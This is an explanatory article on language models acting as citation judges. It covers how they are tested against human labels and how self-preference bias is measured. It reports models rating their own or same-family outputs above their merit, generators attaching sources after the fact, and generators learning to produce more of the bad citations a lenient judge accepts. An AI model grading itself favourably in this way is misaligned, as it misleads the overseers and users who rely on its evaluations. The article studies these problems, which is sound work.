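# Language models as judges of citations: self-preference, shared errors and the limits of self-checking

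## What a citation judge does and when a model is grading itself

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, often answer questions with citations, which are links or numbers after a sentence that point to a web page or document. Researchers call linking a statement to its source "attribution". Citations let readers check an answer, but checking even a short text can take a lot of work. *MiniCheck* (2024), a paper on automatic fact-checking, uses the example of biographies of 110 to 150 words, which each contain 26 to 41 separate facts. Checking every fact against five documents takes 130 to 205 comparisons per biography.

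A citation judge is a model that receives a claim-citation pair, which is one statement and the text of one source cited for it, and decides whether the source supports the statement. The generator is the model that wrote the answer containing the statement. In some systems, one model does both jobs. Whether its verdicts are then as reliable as an unrelated judge's depends on what the judge has to decide and how much it shares with the generator.

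### From an answer to a score

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical pipeline for grading "deep research" reports, the long cited reports that models write after many web searches. A program with no language model in it splits the report into sentences and matches each sentence with its citations. Because models often cite one reference for several claims, the program applies a link at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. A second program fetches each cited page. Each pair of sentence and citation then gets three scores of 0 or 1. A web request determines whether the link opens, and a language model judges whether the page is on the claim's topic and whether it supports the claim's facts.

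Some of the outcome is decided before the judge reads anything. The end-of-passage rule can match a source to a sentence it was never meant to support. For the topic check, the pipeline also cuts each page to 5,000 characters, so the judge never sees the rest. In *DeepResearch Bench*, Du, Xu and colleagues (2025) even have the judge extract the claims, pair them with links and merge duplicates before grading them.

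In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) used the Onweller pipeline to build the Deep-Research Citation Benchmark. It contains 624 pairs of claims and cited sources, taken from a single long report on 25 topics. They planted errors in about 60% of the claims. One claim describes the Taylor series, a calculus tool for approximating functions, as a finite sum of terms, and cites an OpenStax calculus textbook. The source covers Taylor series, so the pair scores 1 for relevance. But it scores 0 for factual support because the source defines the series as an infinite sum, a difference that a reader skimming the source would probably miss.

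The last step turns verdicts into a score. Du and colleagues calculate the share of distinct pairs that pass in each report, then average those shares across reports to get citation accuracy. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) uses the same formula. Each report counts equally, so one with three citations weighs as much as one with three hundred. Du and colleagues therefore also count the supported pairs per report, and the two measures can rank systems differently. Perplexity's research agent had a citation accuracy of 90% with 31 supported pairs per report, while Google's had 81% with 111.

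### What counts as support

Much of this work relies on a standard that Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, named Attributable to Identified Sources, or AIS. Under AIS, a sentence s in context c is attributable to a source P if a generic hearer affirms, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to P, E(c, s)". Here E(c, s) is the meaning of the sentence in that context, spelled out so that it stands alone.

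Their running example shows why claims need to be spelled out. "He was 25 years old" can't be checked by itself. After a conversation about George Harrison's first solo album, it means that Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out. Support includes what a text implies as well as what it states, so a passage that gives his birth date as February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968 supports the claim. The passage never mentions his age, but the reader can calculate it from the dates.

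It is less clear how much a source can support by implication. Rashkin and colleagues imagine a source that lists the running times of three films, and a claim that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the reader must already know that those three films make up the trilogy. The standard is otherwise strict. Human raters first saw the sentence without its source and decided whether they understood it, because seeing the source tempts people to fill in gaps. Then they saw the source and decided whether it supported all of the information in the sentence. A misleading phrase or one slightly altered detail was enough for a "no".

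AIS deliberately measures whether the cited page supports a sentence, not whether the sentence is true. A sentence that accurately repeats a mistaken page is therefore supported even though it is false, and a true sentence is unsupported if the cited page doesn't contain the fact. Rashkin and colleagues measure the quality of the source separately. A language model has more difficulty separating support from truth because it has learned many facts in training. In the Taylor series case, a judge could reach the right verdict without using the page because its training data included calculus textbooks. The judge prompt in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) includes the instruction "Do not fill gaps with memorized world knowledge" to prevent this, but the model may not comply.

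Relevance is a much easier test to pass than support. In the tests by Onweller and colleagues, every leading commercial model scored above 80% on relevance but between 39% and 77% on factual support. When GPT-5.4 could make up to 150 search and reading steps, 99% of its citations were on topic but only 17% passed the fact check. Judges can also mix the two tests. Leung and colleagues' relevance prompt also asks whether the page provides supporting information, and relevance accounted for 263 of the 378 decisions on which their labelling models disagreed.

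A judge that sees only the claim and the source also cannot tell whether the generator used the source. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, give the example of a model that uses what it learned in training to write that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then attaches a document that happens to agree. They call this post-rationalization. The document does support the claim, so the citation looks exactly like one from a model that drew the claim from the document.

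Detecting post-rationalization takes an experiment on the generator. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) asked a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It answered Heath Ledger and cited the Heath Ledger article. They then copied four words of that answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon instead. Across two sets of Wikipedia-based questions, the citation moved to the text with the planted words about one time in seven. The rate was one in eleven on a third set and 3% on web pages. Wallat and colleagues had reported that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful, but they tested a different model and counted only answers in which the planted words reappeared. Both studies measure how often planted words move a citation, which may differ from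 how often models post-rationalize when nobody has tampered with the text.

### Precision and recall

*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) uses two scores to distinguish citing badly from citing too little, which a single average can't do. TREC is a long-running series of contests for search systems, and RAG (retrieval-augmented generation) means fetching passages and writing an answer from them. Judges give 1 point for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. Weighted precision is the total points divided by the number of citations, and weighted recall is the same total divided by the number of sentences.

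If the first sentence of a three-sentence answer cites a passage that partly supports it, the second cites one that fully supports it, and the third cites nothing, the answer earns 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 points. Precision is 1.5 / 2 = 0.75 and recall is 1.5 / 3 = 0.5. The uncited sentence lowers recall but not precision, while an extra citation that didn't support its sentence would lower precision. To save money, the TREC assessors graded only the first citation in each sentence, so in their data the two measures differ only when some sentence has no citation.

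Papers use different rules for sentences with several citations. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) measures recall by joining all the passages a sentence cites and checking whether together they support it. For precision, it penalizes a citation if it cannot support the sentence alone and the other citations support the sentence without it. *MiniCheck* instead counts a sentence as supported if any single document supports it. A claim that needs one fact from each of two pages passes the recall rule but fails *MiniCheck*'s, so scores from different papers are often not comparable even when they have the same name.

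### Three kinds of judge

Gao and colleagues used TRUE, an entailment classifier, which is a model trained to decide whether one text (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis). TRUE has 11 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. With the cited passages as the premise and the sentence as the hypothesis, it returns 1 if the passages imply the sentence and 0 if they don't.

A small model can be trained specifically to judge whether a source supports a claim. The best *MiniCheck* model has 770 million parameters. For part of its training data, the researchers had GPT-4 write documents in which each fact of a claim follows only from two sentences read together, then write versions with one of those sentences removed. The model learned from these pairs to check every fact in a claim. It matched GPT-4's accuracy at a four-hundredth of the cost, and *The Curious Case of Factuality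 Finetuning* (2025) still chose it over several prompted models because it was accurate and fast.

The third kind is a general chat model with a grading prompt. TREC used GPT-4o. Its prompt borrowed the AIS test, suggesting that the model check whether "according to the citation" fits in front of the statement, and told it to return one of three labels with no explanation. Such a judge can be small. The CheckThat! 2026 contest scored citations with a one-billion-parameter Llama model. One team's paper, *UTS at CheckThat! 2026* (2026), described that model as generous and driven by surface patterns.

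Of these, only the prompted general model is likely to also be the generator. But a specialized judge can still be trained partly on the output of a model it grades. GPT-4 wrote some of the documents and claims in *MiniCheck*'s training data and checked some of the labels, so the small model may have learned some of GPT-4's criteria for what counts as support.

### Measuring a judge's errors

To test a judge, researchers compare it with gold labels, which are human verdicts on the same pairs. Suppose a person and a judge grade 100 pairs, with these invented results:

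| Gold label | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Unsupported | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Total | 78 | 22 | 100 |

The false acceptance rate, which papers usually call the false positive rate, is the share of unsupported citations that the judge passes, here 6 / 20, or 30%. The false rejection rate, or false negative rate, is the share of supported citations that the judge fails, here 8 / 80, or 10%. Pass-rate drift is the judge's pass rate minus the gold pass rate, here 78% − 80% = −2 points. Drift is positive when the judge is too lenient overall and negative when it is too strict. Drift near zero can be misleading because the two kinds of error offset each other, and in this table 14 wrong verdicts produce a drift of only −2 points.

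Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for chance. The judge and the person agree on 86 of the 100 pairs. If each gave the same number of passes at random, they would agree on 0.78 × 0.80 + 0.22 × 0.20 = 66.8% of pairs. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance: (0.86 − 0.668) / (1 − 0.668) ≈ 0.58. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. When there are more than two grades, some papers, such as *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), add a weighted kappa, which penalises confusing "fully supported" with "not supported" more than confusing neighbouring grades.

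The correction matters because most measures give a lenient judge a high score when most citations are good. A judge that passed all 100 pairs without reading them would agree with the person 80% of the time. It would score 0.89 on F1, a common summary of precision and recall for the "pass" verdict, compared with 0.91 for the judge in the table. But its kappa would be 0 and its false acceptance rate would be 100%.

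The reliability of a pass also depends on the mix of good and bad citations. In the table, 6 of the 78 passed citations are bad, or about 8%. If only 20 of the 100 citations were good and both error rates stayed the same, the judge would pass 18 good citations and 24 bad ones, so more than half of the passed citations would be bad. Leung and colleagues' benchmark has a similar mix, with factual support in only 18% of pairs.

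### Degrees of "self"

"A model grading itself" can mean several things, and they differ in what the judge shares with the generator.

| Degree | What they share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same conversation | The model, plus everything it has written so far | A model checks its own draft before replying |
| Same model, fresh session | The model only | Gemini 2.5 Flash grades a report by Gemini 2.5 Flash |
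| Same family | A developer or a common ancestor model | Gemini 2.5 Flash grades a report by Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Different developer | Perhaps some training data | Gemini 2.5 Flash grades a report by OpenAI's agent |

In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), no judge scores its own output, so any favouritism it finds is towards the judge's model family. Company names are only a rough guide to family. Three of the models Khan and Bhuyan tested, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, come from separate papers but all started from the same Qwen model.

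A model grades itself most directly inside answering systems. *OpenScholar* (2024), which answers scientific questions from the literature, has its generator draft an answer, write feedback on the draft, revise it, and verify the citations. Self-RAG, an earlier system, goes further. As Leung and colleagues describe it, the model marks whether each citation has support while it is still writing the answer.

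Leaderboards mix the other degrees, often within one table. On *DeepResearch Bench*, Gemini 2.5 Flash judged its own citations (82% passed) and those from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro research agent (81%), OpenAI's agent (78%) and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet (94%). These pass rates are not evidence for or against favouritism, because there are no human labels to show how many of each system's citations should have passed.

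Google's FACTS Grounding leaderboard grades whole answers, not single citations, against a supplied document. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025), which describes the first version, found that models rated their own outputs 3.23% higher on average. The second version, described in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), averages the verdicts of Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 to reduce the bias of any one judge. Both judges are also ranked on the leaderboard, so every Gemini or GPT entry gets half its grounding score from itself or a related model, while Claude and Grok entries get none of theirs that way. Averaging reduces any advantage this gives the Gemini and GPT entries but doesn't remove it.

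The overlap can also affect the gold labels. Leung and colleagues created theirs by having a human reviewer check and correct the verdicts of six language models, two of which were also among the eight judges they tested. They argue that this does not explain their main findings, partly because a human settled every disputed case. But a mistake that all six models shared would have been easier for the reviewer to miss.

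Judges are also used in training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers and shifts towards those that earn a high reward, which a judge can supply. *DR Tulu* (2025) trains a research agent on a judge's scores of 0, 0.5 or 1 for each item on a list of criteria, and *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) includes the quality of each claim's citations in the reward. Any of the four degrees can occur here, and a false acceptance does more damage than on a leaderboard because the generator learns to produce more citations like the one the judge wrongly accepted.

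## How often citation judges are wrong

A judge with no connection to the generator still passes some bad citations and fails some good ones. Self-preference adds to those errors, so measuring it requires knowing how often judges err without it. Several teams have measured this baseline on citations, usually by comparing a judge with people. The results often depend more on the test than on the judge. In some tests judges agree with people about as well as people agree with each other, and in others they do little better than guessing.

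### GPT-4o against human assessors

At TREC in 2024, GPT-4o and trained assessors from NIST, the US standards institute that runs the contest, graded the same sentences and cited passages. Thakur and colleagues compared their verdicts across 45 submissions and 36 topics. On 22 of the topics the assessors worked from scratch, and they were much readier than the model to find no support at all:

| Grade | Assessors | GPT-4o |
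|---|---|---|
| Full support | 2,752 | 3,110 |
| Partial support | 1,652 | 2,421 |
| No support | 2,338 | 1,211 |

They chose the same grade for 56% of the 6,742 pairs. Random grading in these proportions would produce 34% agreement, so kappa is only about 0.33.

On the other 14 topics, the assessors saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, and agreement rose to 72%. Differences between the topics may explain part of the rise. But assessors probably left many borderline labels unchanged, because the most serious disagreements did not become rarer. GPT-4o chose full support where the assessor chose no support in 6.3% of pairs, compared with 5.9% when assessors labelled from scratch. Gold labels that people make by correcting a model's verdicts may therefore make the model look more accurate than it is.

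A good part of the disagreement between GPT-4o and the human assessors seems to have come from human error. Thakur and colleagues took 537 pairs on which the two had disagreed and asked another person to grade them afresh. For the topics that assessors had graded from scratch, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the original assessor 31%. These are one person's judgments, and the sample excludes every pair on which GPT-4o and the assessor agreed, so the result doesn't show how often GPT-4o was right overall.

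Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta, graded the same 537 pairs and agreed with GPT-4o even more strongly, with a kappa of 0.60 on the from-scratch topics. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two models may have overused the middle grade in the same way. Both gave "partial support" to about half of the pairs, while the independent person found half of them fully supported.

Some of the mistakes are easy to recognize. One sentence said that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated, and an assessor marked it as unsupported even though the passage gave both ages. Another assessor, perhaps relying on memory, marked a sentence about Swift and Harry Styles as fully supported, although its passage never mentioned Styles. GPT-4o judged both correctly. Its own errors included treating police and security specialists as the same thing, overlooking the end of a long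 sentence, and rating claims as partially supported when the passage only shared a theme with them.

Many of these errors average out when ranking whole systems. Kendall's tau, which measures how often two rankings put a pair of systems in the same order, was above 0.79 between GPT-4o's scores and the assessors', so the two rankings agreed on roughly nine pairs in ten. Judging by their names, several submissions used GPT-4o to write their answers, so even this baseline may contain some self-preference.

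### Newer judges

Judges newer than GPT-4o show a similar bias. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-OSS 120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, with NIST assessors on 17 longer questions. The model again ranked systems much as people did, but it gave nearly every submission a higher score, typically by about 13 points of weighted precision on a 100-point scale.

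The judge raised some submissions' scores much more than others. One went from 78 with the assessors to 82 with the judge, while another went from 49 to 80. Some pairs also changed order. "gpt41" beat "hltcoe-gpt5.searcher" by 57 to 41 with the assessors but lost by 63 to 68 with the judge. Both submissions are named after OpenAI models, so favouritism towards a shared developer cannot by itself explain why the judge raised one by 6 points and the other by 27.

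Smaller checks often report closer agreement. *FACTUM* (2026), a paper on detecting bad citations from a model's internal activity, compared Llama 3.1 70B with two people on 100 judgments. The model's average kappa with them was 0.68, close to the 0.71 between the two people. *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (2026) reports 81% exact agreement and a kappa of 0.71 for a Qwen3 judge on 200 statements. Its authors did the human grading themselves and counted partial support as no support, which removes the grade that caused the most trouble at TREC.

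In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), researchers and a model judge agreed 69% of the time on whether a claim had full support. In 85% of the disagreements, the judge found full support and the researchers did not. Leaving out one system, whose claims people also struggled to interpret, raised agreement to 75%, so part of the apparent judge error came from those unclear claims.

### When judges agree with each other but not with people

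AttributionBench, a 2024 test set, combines human verdicts on cited answers from several older collections. According to the summary of the original results in *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026), even a version of GPT-3.5 trained further for the task scored only about 80% on macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "supported" and "unsupported". Most errors involved nuances the model missed.

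In *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026) had two much stronger models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, each label 160 items from AttributionBench, 40 from each of four collections. The models agreed closely with each other (kappa 0.83) but only moderately with the human labels (about 0.47). Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 matched the human labels on 93% and 88% of items in AttributedQA, a collection of short factual claims, but on only 58% and 63% in ExpertQA.

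With 40 items per collection, each of the ExpertQA figures could be off by about 15 points, but the gap between the collections is too wide to be sampling error. The labels may be part of the problem. Ding and colleagues call ExpertQA underspecified, and all eight of the other automatic scorers they tried were also weak on it. The result on a third collection, from Stanford, is harder to attribute to the labels, because the two models had a kappa of 0.90 with each other and still diverged from people. Agreement between judges is therefore poor evidence that they are right, which also limits how much the FACTS leaderboard gains by averaging a Gemini judge and a GPT judge.

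The cheaper scorers were even less predictable. Ding and colleagues measured them with AUROC, the chance that a scorer ranks a randomly chosen supported pair above a randomly chosen unsupported one, so guessing would score 0.5. An entailment classifier scored 0.90 on AttributedQA but 0.53 on LFQA, a collection of long answers. BERTScore, which only measures how similar two texts are, scored 0.91 on LFQA. Answer length alone does not explain the classifier's drop, because it ranked first on another collection of long answers with shorter evidence. Claude Opus 4.8, prompted to give scores, had an AUROC between 0.73 and 0.92 on the four collections, although it gave no usable score for 15% of its items. A judge's accuracy on one collection is therefore a weak guide to its accuracy on another.

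### Eight judges on one report

In the Deep-Research Citation Benchmark, Leung and colleagues compared eight current models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as judges on the same 624 pairs. On factual support, F1 ranged from 0.65 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.75 for Claude Opus 4.6, but all eight confidence intervals overlapped, so the test does not show which judge is best. The most expensive judge cost 49 times as much per decision as the cheapest, but GPT-5-mini, the third cheapest, was the most accurate on relevance.

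Similar F1 scores concealed very different habits. False rejection rates on factual support ranged from 18% for GPT-5.4-mini to 47% for GPT-OSS-120B. The number of bad citations each judge accepted follows from its F1 and false rejection rate, which gives this comparison:

| Judge | Good citations rejected | Bad citations accepted | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 21 of 115 | about 71 of 509 | about 92 |
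| GPT-OSS-120B | 54 of 115 | about 12 of 509 | about 66 |

GPT-OSS-120B makes fewer mistakes on this benchmark because it is strict and most of the citations are bad. It would be the worse judge for a system that usually cites well. If 80 of every 100 citations were good and both judges kept the same error rates on good and on bad citations, GPT-OSS-120B would make about 38 errors per 100 citations and GPT-5.4-mini about 17.

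Leung and colleagues conclude that judges mainly err by rejecting good citations, because the eight judges caught most planted errors. The judges rejected about 86% of claims with the subtlest changes, such as crediting a finding to the wrong person, and nearly all claims that reversed the truth. But only about 60% of the claims had planted errors, while 82% of pairs lacked factual support. So a fair number of the bad citations must involve unaltered claims, which the detection rates for planted errors do not cover.

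The confidence intervals reflect only how much the scores would vary with a different sample of pairs from the benchmark's one report, and the scores could change more with a different report. The gold labels may also contain errors shared by the six models that drafted them. On the 115 factual-support decisions where those models disagreed, none matched the human reviewer more than 67% of the time.

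### The same answers, from 3% to 18% unsupported

Goo, Kim and colleagues (July 2026) showed in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* how much the measured rate of unsupported citations can depend on the judge. They had four open models answer scientific questions using two published research pipelines and a bare set-up without retrieval. Five judges then checked the same citations. The most lenient judge marked about 3% as unsupported, and the strictest marked about 18%. On any one set of outputs, the highest rate was three to six times the lowest.

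They had first tested the judges on 208 human-labelled pairs from SciFact, a collection of scientific claims and evidence:

| Judge | False rejection | False acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B, a small model trained to check attribution | 10% | 46% |
| OpenScholar's citation checker | 50% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 54% | 8% |
| RAGAS, a toolkit for grading RAG answers | 70% | 4% |
| DeBERTa-NLI, an entailment classifier | 75% | 3% |

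AttrScore-3B, GPT-4o and DeBERTa-NLI also produce continuous scores, which separated good pairs from bad ones about equally well on SciFact (AUROC 0.87 to 0.90). Much of the difference between these judges therefore comes from the cutoff each one uses to accept a citation. According to Goo and colleagues, much of the rise from 3% to 18% comes from strict judges rejecting good citations.

That is plausible, but the SciFact error rates cannot show how much of the rise it explains. If DeBERTa-NLI wrongly rejected 75% of good citations in the models' answers, it would have marked at least 75% of them unsupported, and it marked no more than about 18%. The SciFact pairs must be much harder for it than the citations in these answers. Without human labels for the answers, nobody can tell whether 3% or 18% is closer to the true rate.

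The judges also disagreed about which citations were bad. On 300 cited sentences, pairs of judges drawn from AttrScore-3B, GPT-4o and DeBERTa-NLI had agreement scores of 0.90 to 0.96 on which citations were supported, but only 0.27 to 0.30 on which to flag. Theflagging score is twice the number of citations both judges in a pair flagged, divided by the total number of flags from the two. A difference in strictness can lower this score even if both judges rank the citations identically. If one judge flagged 3% of citations and the other flagged the same 3% plus another 15%, the score would be 2 × 3 / (3 + 18) ≈ 0.29.

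Differences in strictness alone cannot explain such low agreement between all three pairs of judges, though. With three judges spread over a sixfold range, at least two must be fairly similar in strictness. If those two ranked citations alike, they would agree on well over half of their flags by this measure. They did not, so the judges must also differ about which citations are the worst. This matters more than the overall rate for anyone who uses a judge to choose citations for human review, because a different judge would choose a largely different list.

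### Why judges look lenient in one test and strict in another

GPT-4o was the lenient party at TREC and rejected more than half of the good pairs on SciFact. Part of the contrast comes from what counts as a pass. The TREC results can be turned into a pass-or-fail test in two ways, with very different outcomes:

| What counts as a pass | False acceptance | False rejection | Pass-rate drift |
|---|---|---|---|
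| Full support only | 27% | 26% | +5 points |
| Full or partial support | about 60% | about 7% | +17 points |

The same verdicts make GPT-4o look fairly balanced if partial support counts as a fail and very lenient if it counts as a pass, because GPT-4o often found partial support where the assessor found none.

The prompt can also change how strictly a judge grades. TREC's prompt offered a middle grade, while Leung and colleagues' prompt had none and told judges to give a 0 if facts were missing or unverifiable, which pushes doubtful cases towards rejection. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tested the effect of wording on a related task, deciding whether a long output meets one written requirement. For six judges checking research reports, a stricter prompt changed accuracy by between −4 and +1 points. For records of coding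 work, which were about seven times as long, the change ranged from −9 to +12. A prompt that makes one judge more accurate can therefore make another less accurate.

Peng and colleagues found that judges erred mainly by treating partial evidence as enough or by adding a condition that the requirement did not contain. The same model could be strict on one task and lenient on another, as GPT-5.4 was with coding records and research reports, respectively. Testing a citation judge on short factual claims may therefore not show how strict it will be with a long synthesis.

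In that study the top three judges also made mostly different mistakes, with an average overlap of 16% on research reports. This seems to conflict with Ding and colleagues' finding that two models agreed with each other more than with people. A likely reason for the difference is that Peng and colleagues removed unclear requirements before labelling. Models may share an interpretation of unclear requirements that people do not, so removing those requirements may leave mostly errors specific to each model.

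Some bad citations are also much easier to spot than others. Goo and colleagues set a cutoff for a statistical guard that caught 90% of passages that came from the right paper but did not answer the question. The same cutoff caught only 37% of the SciFact pairs that people had labelled unsupported. In those pairs the passage is on topic but does not back the specific claim, which is closer to the mistakes that real systems make. Tests that use swapped passages or obvious planted errors as bad examples will therefore tend to make judges look better than they are in use.

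Finally, a judge may reject a good citation because it wasn't shown the relevant text. Goo and colleagues warn that checking only the start of a passage can inflate the share of citations judged unsupported several times over.

### Comparing published rates

A published pass rate mixes the quality of the citations with the errors of the judge. If s is the true share of supported citations, r the false rejection rate and a the false acceptance rate, the published rate p is

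p = s(1 − r) + (1 − s)a,

and so

s = (p − a) / (1 − a − r).

The second formula recovers the true share only if r and a were measured on citations similar to those being judged. For example, applying DeBERTa-NLI's SciFact error rates to the scientific answers would give a supported share above 100%, which is impossible.

Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest factual support of the 14 models Onweller and colleagues tested, at 77%. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 69%, GPT-5.2 59%, GPT-5.4 48%, GPT-5 Mini 39% and GPT-OSS-120B 24%. The team calibrated the judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand. A sample of that size can catch a bad prompt but leaves the judge's error rate uncertain. If a reviewer found 10 mistakes in 100 verdicts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 17%.

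If the judge treated all systems alike, it rejected at most about 23% of good citations, since 77% of Claude Opus 4.5's citations passed. GPT-5.4's published pass rate of 48% is compatible with very different shares of supported citations. If the judge rejected 23% of good citations and accepted no bad ones, 62% of GPT-5.4's citations were really supported. If it rejected no good citations but accepted 27% of bad ones (GPT-4o's rate at TREC under the stricter rule), 28% were supported.

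Differences within the table are more reliable than the scores themselves, because one judge graded every system. The effect of longer searches is also more reliable than the scores. GPT-5.4's factual support fell from 79% with at most 2 search and reading steps to 17% with up to 150, while Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 80% to 58%. For the judge alone to cause GPT-5.4's drop, it would have to reject no more than about one in five good citations after short searches but about four in five after long ones, so some of the decline is very likely real. But longer searches may also produce more sentences that combine facts from several pages, and a judge that checks one page at a time will fail these. The uneven gains at TREC in 2025 are another reason not to give much weight to small gaps between systems.

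Comparisons between papers are much weaker. On *DeepResearch Bench* in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash passed at least 78% of the citations from each of four leading systems, a rate that none of Onweller and colleagues' 14 models reached in 2026. This does not show that citations got worse, because the two projects differed in the judge, the prompt and the way they matched sentences with sources. Goo and colleagues found that changing the judge alone produced a gap of up to sixfold. Onweller and colleagues do not name their judge model, so readers cannot tell whether it was one of the 14 models or closely related to one.

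## How self-preference is measured

Self-preference means rating one's own output higher than its quality warrants. Measuring it requires an independent estimate of quality, because pass rates alone can't reveal it. The methods differ mainly in where they get that estimate.

The studies in this section tested judges on chat answers, summaries, translations, maths problems and medical questions, but none tested them on citations. Most had judges choose the better of two answers rather than decide whether a source supported a claim. The methods should apply to citation checking better than the numerical results do.

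### Win rates

The simplest measure compares the scores a judge gives itself with the scores it gives everyone else:

raw gap = average score for own answers − average score for other models' answers.

When a judge compares pairs of answers, self-preference can be measured as the share of comparisons in which it picks its own. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) measured self-preference on news summaries and found that it rose with a model's ability to recognise its own text.

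A raw gap can't separate favouritism from merit, because a model that always writes the better answer and judges perfectly will pick its own answer every time. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues had a version of this problem in their 2023 paper, which introduced the MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena tests and made model judges popular. They compared win rates under model and human judges, and concluded that they could not tell from their data whether the models favoured themselves.

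### Subtracting a gold verdict

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, take quality out by subtraction. Their DBG score is

DBG = win rate of the judge's answers according to the judge − win rate of the same answers according to a gold judge.

The DBG score is based on a simple model of how a judge chooses between its own answer and another. In this model, δ is the true quality of the judge's answer minus that of the other, b is the judge's bias towards its own answer, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns a difference into a probability. The judge picks its own answer with probability σ(δ + b), and an unbiased judge would pick that answer with probability σ(δ). The score is the average of σ(δ + b) − σ(δ), which is zero when b is zero. For the gold verdict, Chen, Wang and colleagues combined the votes of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, none of which they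 were testing.

One of their comparisons shows why subtracting the gold judges' win rate matters. On AlpacaEval, a set of everyday instructions, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own answers a 52.3% win rate against those of Llama 3.1 70B. The gold judges put Qwen's win rate at 54.5%, so its DBG score is −2.2 points and it slightly underrated itself. Llama put Qwen's win rate at 50.0% on the same pairs, so comparing only the two models' judgments would suggest mild self-preference by Qwen.

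Small DBG scores are hard to interpret because the gold verdict is only an estimate. On 100 pairs that people also judged, the gold verdict matched theirs 74% of the time. The overall win rates were closer, at 66% for the gold judges and 63% for people, but that three-point difference is as large as many of the DBG scores for big models.

The formula also counts every other kind of judging error as bias. Chen, Wang and colleagues report that small models are far more biased than large ones, with DBG scores of 41.7 points for a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters and 2.1 for one with 14 billion. But if a weak model's answers deserve to win 8% of the time and it picks winners at random, it will choose its own answers 50% of the time and get a DBG score of 42 without any tendency to favour them.

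### A regression with a term for authorship

Comparing scores, as opposed to picks, brings in another problem. A judge that gives everyone high marks will score its own answers above the human marks, and so will appear to favour itself. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, deal with this by fitting an equation to all the scores at once:

judge's score = α + δ_j + β_j S + γ_j [own answer] + λ_F [same family] + η_d + error.

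S is the average human score for the answer, δ_j is how lenient judge j is with all models, and β_j is how closely its scores follow the human ones. Each bracket equals 1 if the description inside it is true and 0 if not, so γ_j is the bonus the judge gives its own answers and λ_F is the bonus it gives to other models in its family. α is a constant, and η_d adjusts for the aspect of quality being scored, such as helpfulness or completeness. In a simulated example with β = 0.8 and γ = 0.25, an answer that people score at 0.5 gets 0.4 from the judge if another model wrote it and 0.65 if the judge wrote it.

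The real data came from nine models that each answered 596 prompts. Three trained people and all nine models scored the answers on six aspects of quality. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers higher than the human scores predicted. Two older Claude models showed almost no such bias, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers lower than predicted. GPT and Claude judges also favoured answers from other models in their own family, while Llama and Mistral judges did not.

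The self-preference Spiliopoulou and colleagues found was small in absolute terms, roughly 0.02, but nearly all average scores were between 0.9 and 1, so a shift of that size could reverse the order of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Of the six aspects, faithfulness is the closest to citation support, since it concerns whether an answer reflects its input without adding anything. Results varied more on this aspect. Mistral Large favoured its own answers more than it did on other aspects, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers especially harshly, although people saw little difference between the models.

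This measurement depends on the human scores capturing quality. All three people gave the same score 81% of the time, but almost all scores were high, and agreement beyond chance was weak (0.28 on a scale where 1 is perfect). If people miss real differences between answers, a strong model that detects them will seem to favour itself. Spiliopoulou and colleagues got similar results when they replaced the human scores with averages from models outside the judge's family, and also when they added answer length to the equation. They could not rule out that a judge and its own answers share a style that people value less.

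### Pairs of equal quality

Another approach is to compare only answers that are about equally good. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had 20 models answer the same 100 AlpacaEval questions. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were not among the 20, scored every answer from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.25. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 of each other.

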